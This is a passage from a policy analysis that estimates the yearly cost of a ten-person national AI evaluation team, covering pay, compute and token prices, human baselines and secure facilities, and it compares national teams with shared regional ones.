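A simple first guess is ten staff at $150,000 each, $500,000 for models and computing, $500,000 for outside specialists, and $200,000 for travel and liaison. Published prices allow better estimates for most of these figures.

The British institute competes for the same people, so its pay is a useful reference. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The midpoint is about $140,000, and adding 30% for pensions, payroll taxes and office space brings the cost per person to $182,000 a year, or $3,500 a week.

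Ten people could run about six question-and-answer tests and three agent tests a year, with time left to advise ministries. Each agent test here has 100 tasks, and five models attempt each task five times. Each attempt is priced at $26.54, which Artificial Analysis reports for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. This price is deliberately high to avoid underestimating the cost, since Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index.

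| Models and computing | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six question-and-answer tests | 90,000 answers at 8 cents | $7,000 |
| Three agent tests | 7,500 attempts at $26.54 | $199,000 |
| One set of ten very long tasks | 250 attempts at $85 | $21,000 |
| Trial runs and corrections | Half as much again | $114,000 |
| A rented server for open-weight models | Eight H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each | $175,000 |
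| Total | | $516,000 |

The outside specialists would include the people who read sample answers, at $45,000 a year, and doctors, tax lawyers and security experts, whose 1,000 hours of advice would cost $150,000 at $150 an hour. The team also needs skilled people to attempt some of the agents' tasks for comparison. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, that much work would cost up to about $85,000.

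| Item | First guess | Revised estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | $1.5 million | $1.82 million | British pay plus 30% |
| Models and computing | $0.5 million | $0.52 million | Published prices, assumed number of tests |
| Outside specialists | $0.5 million | $0.28 million | Assumed hourly rates |
| Travel and liaison | $0.2 million | $0.10 million | 20 trips at an assumed $5,000 |
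| Total | $2.7 million | $2.72 million | |
| Per inhabitant | 54 cents | 54 cents | |

The totals match by coincidence, because higher pay cancels the savings elsewhere. Pay is also the figure most likely to vary between countries. The Swiss medical regulator's extra staff cost CHF 240,000 each, or about $300,000. At that rate the team would cost $3.9 million a year, or 78 cents per inhabitant. Halving the number of agent tests would save only about $150,000, including the trial runs.

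### Why testing gets cheaper and more expensive at once

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability drops 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The 15,000 answers in the Norwegian example would have cost $4,500 at the first price and $6 at the second.

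*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found prices falling more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. But it also found that running the newest models was becoming three to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. A safety team needs to test new models, so it can't wait for lower prices. It benefits from falling prices mainly when it rechecks an ordinary chatbot after an update.

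Longer tasks also cost more to run. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. By UK AISI's estimates, a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, which could use up most of the savings from lower prices.

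If a billion tokens cost $850 instead of $85, each week-long attempt would cost ten times as much, and the 250 in the budget would come to about $210,000 instead of $21,000.

A team that saves money by stopping agents early can reach a falsely reassuring result. When the British institute raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14. No model it tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A small team should therefore publish its limit and say whether scores were still rising when it stopped. On a test of health advice, however, tokens beyond the usual limit made no difference. A team that concentrates on such questions can use much less computing power.

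Human comparisons become more expensive for the same reason. The best public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt would cost about $4,000. Five people attempting 20 such tasks would cost around $400,000, more than the budget for outside specialists.

Secure facilities would add to the cost. The team could test public models on ordinary questions without them, but a developer would expect them before sharing an unreleased model. Two security specialists would add $364,000 a year at the team's average cost, and a protected room or a separate network would be extra. The EU's difficulty in agreeing on secure access to Mythos suggests that arranging such access can also take months.

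### What ten people can cover

Local-language testing, such as the Norwegian benefits test, is the best use of a small team. The team can also check government systems as a whole, including which documents a chatbot searches and when it hands a question to a person. A model that passed a general test may still fail when an agency connects it to outdated rules.

The team can also keep ministries from misreading other people's results. In one version of a customer-service test for airlines, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, according to the Hugging Face article. A supplier could truthfully advertise a score of 40% on that version, and a minister would have no reason to suspect that this was barely better than doing nothing. A few days' pay for someone competent to check the score could prevent a bad purchase.

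A team of ten can't test an unreleased closed model unless the developer agrees. Even after release, the developer's safeguards may block dangerous requests, so the team's tests may understate what the underlying model can do. The team can remove many safeguards from an open-weight model, but its findings may not apply to the most capable closed models.

Such a team also couldn't assess biological risks. To judge whether a model's instructions would help someone make a weapon, the team would need experienced biologists, secure data and possibly laboratory work. It could partly assess cyber risks. It could run public hacking challenges for a few thousand dollars, and a country with good cyber specialists could design its own. But The Last Ones has no defenders and starts with the attacker inside the network, so a high score doesn't show whether a model could break into a well-defended network.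 The team would need a partner's help to test that.

### Hiring against private salaries

About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, according to the Hugging Face article. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research jobs in the United States at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. If the small state paid salaries of $300,000, plus the same 30% for overheads, its staff would cost $3.9 million and the whole team $4.8 million, or 96 cents per inhabitant.

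A government could afford such salaries, but it might struggle to explain why a tester earned more than the prime minister. It would do better to pay a few experienced people well and train the rest. Statisticians and cyber specialists already have much of the necessary knowledge, and fixed-term posts would let university researchers join without giving up their academic careers. Some people will also accept lower pay for public work, particularly if they can stay in their own country instead of moving to San Francisco.

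Losing staff is a bigger danger for a team of ten than for the British institute. If the small team's only two agent specialists left for a developer, it might have to stop its work on agents for a year. Shared documentation and exchanges with other institutes would reduce the damage, but the team should still expect to spend part of every year recruiting.

### A national team or a regional one

Adan and colleagues suggested regional institutes and joint funding for members with few resources, but they did not estimate how much countries would save by sharing. As a rough comparison, if five neighbouring countries of five million people each ran a separate team, the teams would employ 50 people and cost about $13.6 million a year in total.

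Instead, the countries could set up a regional team of 25 and keep two people each at home, 35 in all. At the same average cost, staff would come to $6.4 million. Adding twice the computing cost of one national team, $0.8 million for outside specialists and $0.3 million for travel would bring the total to $8.5 million. Each country would pay $1.7 million, or 34 cents per inhabitant, and share a team more than twice the size of the one it could have had alone.

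A regional team would need to run each general test only once. It could also afford security staff and several people with the same speciality, so one resignation would do less harm. A developer might take an access request more seriously from a team that represented 25 million people.

The savings are smaller for local work. Five languages still need five sets of questions and readers, and each government has its own systems to check. The countries would also have to agree on whose test came first. If Latvia needed an answer before signing a contract in March, a test in June would be too late. A government may also not want its neighbours to read about weaknesses in its tax system. The two people at home could handle some of this, but they couldn't replace a national team.

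For a country of five million, the choice between a national team and a regional one is fairly close. A national team is affordable and answers faster, but a regional team can attempt harder tests. The smallest states have a much stronger case for sharing. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would pay nearly $7 per inhabitant for the team of ten and would have to recruit them from a workforce smaller than that of many cities. It could more sensibly employ two people to test models in Icelandic and check government purchases, and buy a share in a Nordic team for the rest.
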